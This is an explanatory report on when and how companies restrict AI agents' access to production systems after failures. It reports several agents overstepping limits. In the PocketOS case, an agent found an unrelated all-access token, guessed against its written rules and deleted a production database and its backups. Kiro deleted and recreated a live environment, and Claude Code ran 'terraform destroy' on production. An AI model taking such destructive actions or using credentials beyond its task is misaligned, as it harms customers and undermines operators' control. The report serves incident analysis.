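# Restricting AI agents' access to production systems after failures, and what the restrictions cost

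## AI agents in software operations and the access they use

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools, for example by running commands or changing settings. Software companies now let agents investigate faults, change configuration and deploy code on production systems, which are the live software and data that customers use. When an agent causes damage there, the company must decide whether to withdraw or limit the agent's access, how to do it, and when to restore it. A restriction is any rule or technical limit that withdraws an agent's access or sets conditions on it. Restrictions can prevent a second failure, but they also hand work back to people, who may do it more slowly.

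### What software operations consists of

Software operations is the work of keeping a service running after it is written. Companies organise this work under names such as DevOps and site reliability engineering (SRE). DevOps usually means that the engineers who write the software also help run it. Dynatrace, in *The State of SRE and Platform Engineering* (2026), defines SRE as the discipline that provides dependability, monitoring and incident response.

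Much of the work in software operations is deployment, which means replacing the running version of a program with a new one. An automated pipeline usually builds, tests and releases the new version. Engineers also monitor the running system with software that collects metrics (numbers such as response time), logs (line-by-line records of what a program did) and traces (the path of one request through many components). When a metric crosses a set threshold, the software raises an alarm.

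An incident is an unplanned failure or slowdown of a production system that someone must deal with. The on-call engineer must respond when an alarm fires, at any hour. The response starts with triage, which means deciding whether the alarm is real, what broke and who is affected. Companies commonly judge the response by time to restore, the time from the start of the incident until the service works again. Operations also includes support requests. When a customer reports a failed payment, for example, support staff look up the account, and engineers take over what the support staff cannot solve. A burst of similar complaints may be the earliest sign of an incident.

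Cloud companies now sell agents for software operations. Amazon Web Services (AWS) previewed its DevOps Agent at its re:Invent conference in 2025 and made it generally available in spring 2026, as InfoQ reported in *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026). Microsoft has a comparable product, Azure SRE Agent.

### A slow checkout page, step by step

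Suppose an online shop runs on AWS and its checkout page starts taking eight seconds to load instead of one. An hour earlier, an engineer halved the memory of the small program that calculates delivery charges. An agent responds to the alarm in six steps. Most need read-only access, which is permission to look at logs, metrics, settings or data without changing anything. One needs write access, which is permission to change or delete data, settings, code or infrastructure.

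| Step | What the agent does | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the alarms | Finds which alarms fired, and when | Read-only: list alarms (`cloudwatch:DescribeAlarms`) |
| Query the logs | Finds that the slow requests all wait for the delivery calculation | Read-only: search logs (`logs:FilterLogEvents`) |
| Compare recent changes | Sets the program's current memory against its deployment history | Read-only: view settings (`lambda:GetFunctionConfiguration`) and deployment records |
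| Propose a fix | Posts a message suggesting the old memory setting | None on the production system; permission to post in the team's chat |
| Apply the fix | Restores the old setting | Write: change that program's settings (`lambda:UpdateFunctionConfiguration`) |
| Check the result | Reads the response time again | Read-only: fetch metrics (`cloudwatch:GetMetricData`) |

The read permissions in the table all appear in a sample policy that AWS publishes for customers who want to limit its agent. AWS advises those customers to grant only read permissions, and to name individual actions instead of whole services. It also warns that an agent with too little access may miss a cause in supporting infrastructure, such as a database or a network component. In the shop, an agent that could see only the checkout program would never find the delivery program's missing memory. In a similar example from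 AWS, a link-shortening service slows down, and the cause could be the database, a limit on how many copies of a program may run at once, or a timeout. The agent needs metrics, traces and database readings together to tell these apart.

A company can place an approval gate between the proposal and the fix, which holds the agent's proposed action until a person accepts or rejects it. In the AWS version, the agent's run pauses until the program receives the answer APPROVED or REJECTED. Microsoft explains that approval and permission are separate conditions for its own agent. Permissions determine whether the agent can reach a resource, and the approval setting determines whether it must ask first. Microsoft's agent must satisfy both conditions before it can act.

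For months, AWS's agent could diagnose faults but not repair them. On 25 August 2026, AWS gave customers the option to let it create or modify resources, according to the company's *What's new* page. The option is off by default, and AWS records which operator approved each action. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, published three days later, Takayama (2026) tested the agent on two staged faults. In one, Takayama deleted a firewall rule, which cut an application off from its database. The agent found the cause and wrote a repair plan but could not carry it out, because AWS's list of supported operations did not include the necessary action. In the other, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the agent added the route, which restored the application.

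Two demonstrations are little evidence of how often such an agent is right, but they show how write access can work in practice. Takayama used AWS's ready-made set of write permissions, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), which allows almost everything except managing identities and accounts. For each approved action, however, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation. The agent will not delete resources even if an operator approves.

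The repair to the checkout page is a reversible action, one that someone can undo quickly and completely. Its blast radius, how much of a system or how many customers one wrong action can affect, is also small, because a bad memory setting would slow one page. Deleting the shop's table of orders also takes a single command with write access, but it would affect every customer, and the shop could recover only what was in its backups.

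### Acting on a system and writing code for it

News reports often fail to distinguish between two kinds of event. In the first, an agent runs a command on a production system, and the effect is immediate. In the second, an agent writes code in a developer's working copy, and a person deploys that code, perhaps after review. The agent in the second case may never have had access to production, but its code can still bring down a service. Withdrawing production access would not prevent a failure caused by an agent that never had it, though closer review or better tests might.

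The Financial Times put both into one article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. It covers a rule in Amazon's retail business that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It also covers a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to a cost calculator at AWS, after engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. The sign-off rule concerns code that people submit, while the interruption concerns an agent at work on a live system. (Amazon disputes that AI was the cause.)

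An agent can also write a change and then deploy it. The US standards body NIST lists deploying code to production as an example of an agent action, on its project page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It makes sense to treat an agent that starts a deployment as acting on production, whoever wrote the code.

The following sections are mainly about agents acting on production systems. They also cover AI-written code when the same restriction applies to both. For example, after the December interruption, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which can apply to a person deploying AI-written code as well as to an agent running a command.

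### Three ways an agent gets access

A production system admits any program that presents a valid credential, such as a password, key or token, so an agent's access depends on whose credential it uses.

**The operator's login.** An engineer starts an agent on a laptop, and it runs commands with the engineer's own credentials, which requires no setup. Microsoft calls this delegated access and gives the example of a support agent that reads the tickets its user is allowed to read. The agent gets every permission the engineer has for their whole job, even when it is doing one task. Logs may also attribute the agent's commands to the engineer. In the December case at AWS, a spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected".

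A company can give an AI agent its own account and grant permissions to that account. It can then tell the agent's actions from people's in the logs, and switch the agent off without locking out an engineer. It can also apply least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the permissions its current task needs. When a customer enables DevOps Agent from the support console, AWS creates a role for the agent with read-only permissions for investigation. A separate account also suits an agent that works overnight with no one signed in. However, someone has to maintain the account, and permissions tend to accumulate on accounts that nobody reviews.

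An agent can work through a tool that exposes only selected actions, such as "list slow database queries" and "restart the checkout program". The tool carries out these actions with credentials that the agent never handles. Many such tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Since June 2026, AWS has let coding assistants such as Kiro and Claude use DevOps Agent in this way, so a developer's assistant can request an investigation that runs with DevOps Agent's access. The protection depends on which actions the tool allows, so a tool that accepts any command gives the agent all the access of the login the tool uses.

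Real products mix these routes. The AWS agent can connect to the code-hosting service GitHub with one engineer's personal token, or through an app that the company owns and can set to read-only. Azure SRE Agent normally works under its own identity. If someone asks it to restart a service and that identity has read-only access, the agent requests an administrator's authorisation, uses the administrator's credentials for that one operation, and then returns to its own. Emergency access is also temporary but lasts longer. During an incident, the company grants wider permission for a short, recorded period.

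Official guidance is still in draft. NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), in February and is taking comments on a rolling basis.

### How widely engineers use agents

Agents have become ordinary tools for software engineers, though surveys differ on how many use them. The highest figures come from JetBrains, which makes programming tools and sells its own agents. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found much lower use among 1,100 people surveyed in late April. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% used agents at work at any frequency, up from 31% in the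 2025 survey, and 37% used them daily.

The gap could come partly from who answered. JetBrains counted professional developers and weighted its sample to match the world's developer population, while Stack Overflow's respondents included students, researchers and executives. That cannot explain the whole gap, because the figure was also 59% among Stack Overflow's full-stack developers, who build both the visible and the hidden parts of an application. Our World in Data also cautions that Stack Overflow's annual survey is not a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see it. Both surveys support the claim that a majority of developers use agents, but it remains unclear whether the share is nearer six in ten or nine in ten.

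*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's usage records, rather than survey answers, to study Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Among people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the preceding 28 days, 17.3% of those on business accounts had used Codex, compared with under 1% of those on personal accounts and nearly everyone at OpenAI. The 17.3% is low compared with the survey figures because it covers a single product and because business account holders also include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff. All these figures come from the company that sells Codex, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*.

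People also give agents longer jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that about a quarter of sampled personal users made at least one request in May that a language model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI treats these estimates as a rough guide.

Evidence on operations is thinner. Johnston and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort Codex users by the work they requested, and it placed 11% of business users in DevOps or SRE. "Engineering operations" was also the largest category of output for most seniority levels in the outside companies they examined. That category includes both investigating production faults and routine chores such as merging code changes, so its size does not measure how often Codex accesses a live system. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports in *The pulse of agentic AI in 2026* (2026) that 72%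 use agents for IT operations and DevOps. Its website gives figures of 56% for software engineering and 51% for customer support. The 72% figure does not distinguish agents that only summarise logs from agents that restart servers.

Temporal, which sells software for running automated processes, surveyed more than 500 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Britain for *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026). Of these, 49.1% said that agents were "in production". That may mean only that a company has put an agent into live use, not that the agent has permissions on the systems customers depend on.

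None of these figures measures how many agents have write access to production. The closest is Stack Overflow's finding that 60% of respondents block agents from making unapproved system changes. The remaining 40% can't be used as an estimate of write access, because some of those respondents may run agents that cannot reach a production system.

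## Working out what went wrong and whether access was the cause

A company can revoke an agent's credentials within minutes of a failure, and doing so often makes sense while engineers are still restoring the service. Whether the agent should stay locked out afterwards depends on the cause. Narrower access would have prevented some of the best-documented losses, but it would not prevent an outage caused by faulty code that a person deployed.

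### Questions to answer before restricting anything

Five questions cover most of what a company needs to find out:

- Whose permissions did the agent use? It may have had its own account, run under an engineer's login or found a credential in a file. Closing the agent's account achieves nothing if the agent used some other credential.
- What had people told the agent? This includes the request itself, any standing rules in the project's files, and whatever the operator agreed to along the way.
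- Which check was missing? The company may never have set up an approval gate, an engineer may have switched it off, or someone may have approved an action without knowing what it would affect.
- Could anyone undo the action? It matters how long the repair took and how much data it failed to bring back, as well as whether a backup existed.
- Could a person with the same permissions have done the same damage? If so, a rule that covers only agents leaves the weakness open to staff.

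The answers should come from access logs, the agent's session record and the people involved. Engineers often ask the agent why it acted, but a language model composes its explanation after the event and may get it wrong. In a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders by the debugging company Undo, 93% said that an AI hallucination (a confident false statement by a model) had led to a wrong diagnosis of a fault (reported in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*).

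### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

The December 2025 interruption affected Cost Explorer, the AWS tool that shows customers what they spend on cloud services. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that it lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

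Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions the engineer was using). The company said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. GeekWire placed the region in mainland China. Amazon also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

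Together, the two accounts answer three of the questions. Kiro had the engineer's permissions, which were broader than expected, and no second person had to approve the change. Amazon points out that a person in the same role could have deleted the same environment by hand. On recovery, the accounts give only the reported 13 hours and don't mention lost data.

Neither account includes the engineer's request to Kiro. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but it has not said whether the engineer had changed that setting or approved the deletion. If the engineer approved the deletion, the remedy is better information or a second reviewer, but if the engineer had turned the prompts off, it is a setting that staff cannot change alone.

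The accounts contradict each other less than the tone of Amazon's rebuttal suggests. Damage of this kind takes both a decision to delete something and permission to do it. The Financial Times emphasised the decision, while Amazon emphasised the permission, and both can be right. Amazon does not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. It calls the interruption "brief" without giving a length, so only that word conflicts with the figure of 13 hours. Amazon is also right that a manual action could have had the same result, because the role allowed it. But that does not show how likely an engineer would have been to delete a whole environment to fix a fault, which a company needs to estimate before it sets stricter rules for agents than for staff.

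The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about which part of the company had a second outage. The newspaper reported that employees linked the outage to Amazon Q Developer, a different Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, staff training, and other safeguards that it has not described. Peer review supplies the approval that was missing, and it can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's. The Stack noted that Amazon did not define a "peer" or say whether the rule covers access by an agent. A second reviewer is a standard remedy for user error, which weakens The Decoder's argument that adding such measures only afterwards fits poorly with Amazon's claim of simple user error. A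 more practical concern is that peer review does not narrow an over-broad role, and Amazon's statement does not mention doing so.

### Alexey Grigorev's course database

Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data and machine-learning engineering. In early 2026 he lost the live database behind those courses while working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He gave his account in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview published by Rootly, which sells incident-response software.

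Grigorev managed his systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from written descriptions. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the resources it manages. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

Grigorev wanted a second website to share a network with the course platform, to save money. Claude Code advised a separate Terraform project, but he overruled it. He was also working on a new laptop and had forgotten that the state file, Terraform's list of existing resources, was still on the old one. Without that list, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources instead of five or six. Grigorev had told Claude Code to skip permission prompts, so it started applying the plan while he was still taking in the number. He stopped it and asked it to remove only the new resources, telling it explicitly not to touch production and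 to show him the list of what it would remove first.

Meanwhile, Grigorev copied an archive of the real state file from the old laptop. Claude Code unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's list now contained the production system's resources. The agent then suggested running `terraform destroy` instead of deleting the new resources one by one. He agreed, unaware that the list had changed.

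The command also removed the nightly backups, because AWS deletes a managed database's automatic backups along with the database. AWS still had a hidden copy, but Grigorev had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill before he could ask for it. AWS answered in 40 minutes and took another 24 hours to make the copy available.

The agent had Grigorev's own permissions, and he had switched off its approval prompts. He had clearly told it to leave production alone, but he later approved the command that did the damage. The missing step was to check again what the command would delete. An approval gate would have helped only if it had shown him the production database by name.

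A person could have run the same command, but Grigorev thinks he would not have done so by hand, because he would have known what unpacking that file into that folder would do. He still does not blame Claude. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying he "over-relied on the AI agent". His judgement is made in hindsight, but supervising a job does differ from doing it, and someone who delegates twenty small steps may lose track of the one that changes what the next command affects.

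Afterwards he turned on two settings that block deletion of the database, one in Terraform and one in AWS. He moved the new site into its own Terraform project, and a nightly job now exports a backup to separate storage. He decided against a second AWS account and a formal approval pipeline, which he considered excessive for someone working alone. He would separate the accounts if each service had its own team.

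### PocketOS and its hosting provider

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, as the founder, Jer Crane, described the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, looked for a token that would permit this, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. A single request deleted the production volume and, as far as Crane could tell, its backups.

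PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gave Railway's side. Railway had since recovered all the data from separate disaster backups, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its API, the interface that programs use, carried out deletions immediately. Railway changed the API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, and it delayed the deletion of backups too. It also promised to make each token's scope clearer when a customer creates one.

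Crane had also asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. Railway did not announce one in its post. A 48-hour delay lets automated deployment continue without a person present, but someone has to notice the deletion in time.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Railway replied that narrower tokens existed for a single workspace or project, and that its token-creation page had made the broad one the easiest choice. Both are partly right, since a token confined to the staging environment would have kept this agent out of production, but Railway lists no token that only manages domains.

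The agent also had written rules, some of which it quoted afterwards. One was never to guess, and the agent broke it by guessing, as it later admitted, that the deletion would affect only staging. Another prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them, but git tracks versions of code, so that rule did not strictly cover storage volumes. Crane concluded that written rules are advisory and that the systems an agent connects to, such as the hosting provider's, have to enforce the limits.

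Anyone with a suitable token could have caused the same loss. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) reported on Railway's help forum, in *Postgress volume lost*, deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same API request and losing production data. The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour delay therefore protects people as much as agents.

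However, it protects only against the deletion of a whole volume. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database, leaving the volume intact, asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply called the cases "two very different scenarios" because Railway's safeguards apply to deletions of infrastructure.

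Newer models have also confused test and production systems. Antipov (July 2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's production database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

### How often agents cause damage

Individual cases show how a failure happens but not how common it is. The largest collection of cases without an attacker is in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by Halamish and Tokarev (2026), published by the data-security company Cyera. They gathered 7,246 public records, dated September 2023 to May 2026, from incident databases, the security press and online discussions. They sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases relevant to companies. In 188 of them, an autonomous system directly harmed an organisation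 with no outside attacker.

The collection is useful as a catalogue of what goes wrong. The largest group of harmful outcomes is deletion of data or code, with 65 cases, followed by service or physical disruptions, with 30. The counts need care because the three main categories add up to 218, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. They describe the 188 cases as involving corporate production environments, yet their examples include stranded robotaxis and a user's personal Windows drive. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost data, although Railway had announced a full recovery a month before they wrote.

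Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to the spread of coding agents. More agents would produce more failures even if each agent became safer, and press attention may also have brought more reports. They also expect their count to miss many incidents that companies keep quiet or never notice. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promotes Agent Guardian, the company's product for this kind of risk, so Cyera gains if customers see the problem as large and growing.

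Cyera's series also notes that other groups have begun to record failures that involved no attacker. According to *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I*, the list of top ten risks for agents from OWASP, a security organisation, includes the July 2025 failure at Replit, a platform for building software with AI.

Surveys can include incidents that never became public, because companies answer them directly. The Undo survey that Stokel-Walker covered and Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* are about AI-written code. Other surveys are about what agents do. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) describes a Harris Poll survey of chief information officers (CIOs) for Dataiku. Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident" in the last year* (2026) reports a figure from ServiceNow. Mascellino's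 *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) covers a survey by the research firm EMA, which DSG links to the security company Cequence.

| Report | Who answered | What counted | Share | What the company behind it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stokel-Walker, on Undo | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, July–August 2026 | A production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the last six months | 81% | Debugging tools |
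| Qodo | 500 engineers and engineering leaders at large US companies, March 2026 | At least one AI-related production incident | 89% | Code review tools |
| The News International, on Dataiku | 685 CIOs in eight countries | An agent broke company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers | 53% in the UK, 31% overall | Software for building and governing AI |
| Kelly, on ServiceNow | UK firms | An "agentic security incident" in the last year | 88% | Software for managing IT and agents |
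| Mascellino, on EMA | 202 technology and security leaders | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% | Security for APIs and agents |

Survey results depend heavily on how an incident is defined. Two surveys of British companies, conducted within about a month of each other, found incident rates of 53% and 88%. The 53% counted only policy violations that had consequences, while the 88% counted "agentic security incidents", which could cover much more. In the EMA survey, 65% had seen an agent act outside its scope, but DSG reports that only 29% said this had caused measurable impact. The stricter definitions are a better starting point for estimating a company's chance of real harm.

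The British figure of 53% is uncertain because it probably comes from a small sample. Dataiku surveyed 685 CIOs in eight countries, an average of about 86 per country. If about that many were British, the figure could be off by about 11 percentage points either way through chance alone, which would still leave Britain above the overall 31%. The News International takes the gap as a sign of poor governance in British companies, but British CIOs may equally be better at detecting violations or more willing to admit them.

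None of these sources is enough to calculate how often an agent's action causes damage. That requires counts of both the harmful actions and all the actions agents took on production systems, and Cyera's collection has no count of actions. Its 188 cases are 2.6% of the 7,246 records, but that is a share of published reports, most of which concern other kinds of AI incident.

The surveys count companies with at least one incident, and that number depends heavily on how much each company does. Suppose every AI-written change has the same small chance *p* of causing an incident, independently of the others. A company that deploys *N* changes then has at least one incident with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Undo's 81% fits very different values of *p*:

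| AI-written changes per company in six months | Chance of an incident per change that would produce 81% |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 600 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 6,000 |

Real changes vary in risk and large companies make more of them, so these are illustrations, not estimates. They show that the 81% figure could come from a tool that rarely fails or from one that often does. Engineering leaders also decided for themselves whether an incident was "linked" to AI, and the survey has no matching figure for code that people wrote without AI.

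A fair comparison would give agents and people the same kind of task with the same permissions, then measure how often each failed and how much damage the failures caused. A large operator such as Amazon may have the logs to attempt this. Amazon has said it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it gave no counts.

### Which remedy fits which cause

Because there is no general failure rate, a company has to reason from its own incident. A practical method is to imagine changing one condition at a time and ask whether the damage would still have happened.

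Narrower access is the right remedy when the agent could have finished its task without the permission that allowed the harm. The PocketOS agent was working on staging and did not need to delete a production volume. But PocketOS had never assigned it production access, so a rule keeping agents in staging would have changed nothing. The company had to remove the token from the file and replace it with a weaker one. In the AWS case, the engineer's role was too broad for anyone using it, so narrowing it would limit the harm that staff as well as agents could do.

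Some tasks need dangerous permissions. An agent that cleans up unused cloud resources must be able to delete them, as must an engineer doing the same work. For such tasks, backups and delayed deletion matter most. They limit how long an outage lasts and how much data is lost, though they do not prevent it. The backup has to sit outside the system that the agent can delete, and neither Grigorev's nightly copies nor PocketOS's volume backups did. Someone should also test restoring from the backups, since both founders discovered during the emergency that they did not know which ones would survive.

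Clearer instructions help when the agent did what someone asked and the request was vague or rested on a mistake. They take little effort, and a company should correct a misleading instruction whatever else it does. But instructions alone are poor protection against irreversible actions, given that Grigorev had plainly told the agent to leave production alone. His case calls for the agent to give clearer information to the person approving its actions. A list of the resources that `terraform destroy` was about to delete, including the production database, would probably have stopped him from approving it.

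When a failure comes from code that passed through the normal release process, the remedy is tests and code review. Respondents to Undo's survey said that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. Taking away an agent's login to the live system would not reduce that share, but better tests might, as might releasing new versions to a few customers first.

Most of these incidents had more than one cause, and some causes take longer to fix than others. PocketOS could revoke its token the same day, while a hosting provider's new undo feature or a better set of tests may take weeks. A temporary restriction can provide protection until the slower fix is ready, even when access was not the main cause, provided the company records which fix it is waiting for.

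## Deciding whether to restrict agents, and how far

Once a company has worked out what went wrong, it can leave the agent's access unchanged, remove it permanently, or choose something in between. Suppose the agent at the online shop with the slow checkout page responds to an alarm by giving the delivery program too little memory, and checkout stops working for twenty minutes. The shop could respond in roughly six ways, listed from mildest to strictest.

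| Response | What the shop's agent may still do | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Everything it could do before | The damage was small and easy to undo, or access did not cause it |
| More checks on critical systems | Change minor systems alone; changes to checkout and payments need extra review | A few systems account for most of the possible loss |
| Approval for every change | Investigate freely and propose changes, which wait for a person | The company cannot yet tell safe changes from dangerous ones |
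| Read-only access | Investigate and recommend; a person makes the change | The company does not trust the agent's changes, or its own approvals |
| Temporary halt | Nothing until the company lifts the halt | Nobody knows what happened or whether it could happen again |
| Ban | Nothing, with no planned return | The agent is of little use, or no safeguard would make it acceptable |

### What speaks for each response

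Leaving the agent's access unchanged can be a sound decision. The shop can restore a memory setting in seconds, and it can set a minimum that neither the agent nor an engineer can go below. The minimum removes the cause of the failure without slowing other work. Leaving access unchanged is harder to defend when the next mistake could be much worse than the last.

As a rough rule, an approval gate is worth having if the chance that an action is harmful exceeds *c* / (*f* × *L*), where *c* is the cost of one approval, *f* is the share of harmful actions that the approver catches, and *L* is the loss from one harmful action. Suppose an approval takes $5 of an engineer's time and the engineer catches half of the harmful actions. If a bad memory setting costs $5,000 in lost sales, the gate is worth having only when more than 1 memory change in 500 is harmful. If a harmful deletion of the orders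 table costs $5 million, the threshold is 1 deletion in 500,000.

These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of waiting for approval during an outage. But they show why a company can decide to require approval for deletions without knowing how often its agent makes mistakes, since almost any realistic error rate justifies it. For memory changes, the decision depends on the error rate, which few companies have measured.

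The main argument for adding checks only on critical systems is that reviewers spend their time where a mistake would do serious harm, while agents work as before elsewhere. It is difficult to decide which systems are critical. For example, a shop's delivery program might look unimportant, but checkout cannot finish without it.

Requiring approval for every change avoids that problem, because nobody has to classify systems or actions in advance. The agent can also still help with diagnosis. But this approach relies on the approver noticing bad proposals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Case-by-case approval still blocked more of these actions than rules participants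 had written beforehand.

An agent with read-only access cannot delete a database, even if it concludes that it should and a person agrees, so the protection does not depend on anyone's attention. Many companies outside the software industry already restrict agents this way. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that 90% of retailers, 85% of construction firms and every wholesale firm limit agents to looking things up. With this restriction, a person has to carry out every repair, including the ones the agent would have got right. People may also still act on an agent's wrong answer, as an engineer at Amazon did in 2026.

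A temporary halt suits a company that does not yet know what happened. If an agent found a credential in an unexpected place, for example, other agents may be able to find it too, and the company needs time to check. A halt also stops useful work, so each extra day is justified only if its benefit outweighs the work lost.

A halt also works only if the company can find its agents and switch them off. Many companies assume they can, according to *The State of Agent DLC 2026*, a survey of 700 technology professionals commissioned in July 2026 by Harness, which sells software for releasing and managing code. All the respondents worked at large companies in the United States, India or one of three European countries, and all the companies already had agents in at least a live trial. While 76% believed they could disable or roll back a misbehaving agent within 15 minutes, only 33% had an instant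 off switch. Those without one often relied on a slower manual method, such as redeploying code. They might do better to revoke the agents' credentials, if they know which ones the agents use. Many companies may not even know which agents they have: 77% were confident that their list was complete, while 44% ran tools that would check it.

Banning one kind of action can leave an agent nearly as useful. AWS's DevOps Agent, for instance, does not delete resources even with approval, but it can still investigate faults and repair many of them. Banning agents altogether also removes their help with diagnosis, and such a ban is hard to enforce when agents run under engineers' own logins.

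Companies can combine these responses. The shop might let its agent restart minor programs, require approval for changes to checkout, and forbid it to delete anything.

### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's response to a series of outages in its online shop is the best-documented example of extra checks on critical systems, though the press and Amazon disagree about how much AI was involved.

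*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents at Amazon in one week. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. For six hours on 5 March, they could not check out, see their account information or view prices. NDTV, relying on a Business Insider report about internal documents, reports 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders on 2 March, and 6.3 million lost orders on 5 March.

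According to NDTV, Amazon's coding assistant Q was part of the cause of the 2 March outage. But the larger outage on 5 March happened, according to the internal documents, because someone deployed a change to production without going through the formal process for documenting and approving it.

Amazon's retail business discussed the outages at its weekly operations meeting on 10 March. An early version of a document for that meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for using generative AI.

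Treadwell announced temporary measures that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. Press reports call them a 90-day code safety reset. It covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, the ones that can directly affect customers. NDTV lists three requirements for engineers:

- Two people had to review a change before the engineer made it.
- The engineer had to record the change in an internal tool for documentation and approval.
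- The change had to pass an automated system that applies Amazon's central reliability rules.

For the longer term, Treadwell promised both "deterministic and agentic safeguards", meaning fixed rules that give the same result every time and checks done by AI agents. Amazon therefore planned to use agents for an additional task while it slowed down changes to its systems.

Amazon published a correction of the Financial Times report, saying that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed the engineering team's error and its own systems, which had let the error spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

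Much of this is compatible with the press reports. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if the tool wrote none of the code. Amazon's statement also concerns outages within a single week, whereas the deleted line described incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The statement therefore doesn't establish whether AI contributed to the earlier ones. Nor does the deletion, since an editor might remove a claim because it was wrong or embarrassing.

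Amazon's reported reset is also compatible with its denial that it has a new approval rule for people who work with AI, because the reset applied to important systems whichever tools the engineer had used. The denial does conflict with the Financial Times's report of a senior sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says a spokesperson rejected that report, and describes the denial as covering sign-off on "every AI-assisted change". Roytburg concluded that AI-assisted changes would now get more scrutiny, which is true only in the sense that all changes to those important systems would.

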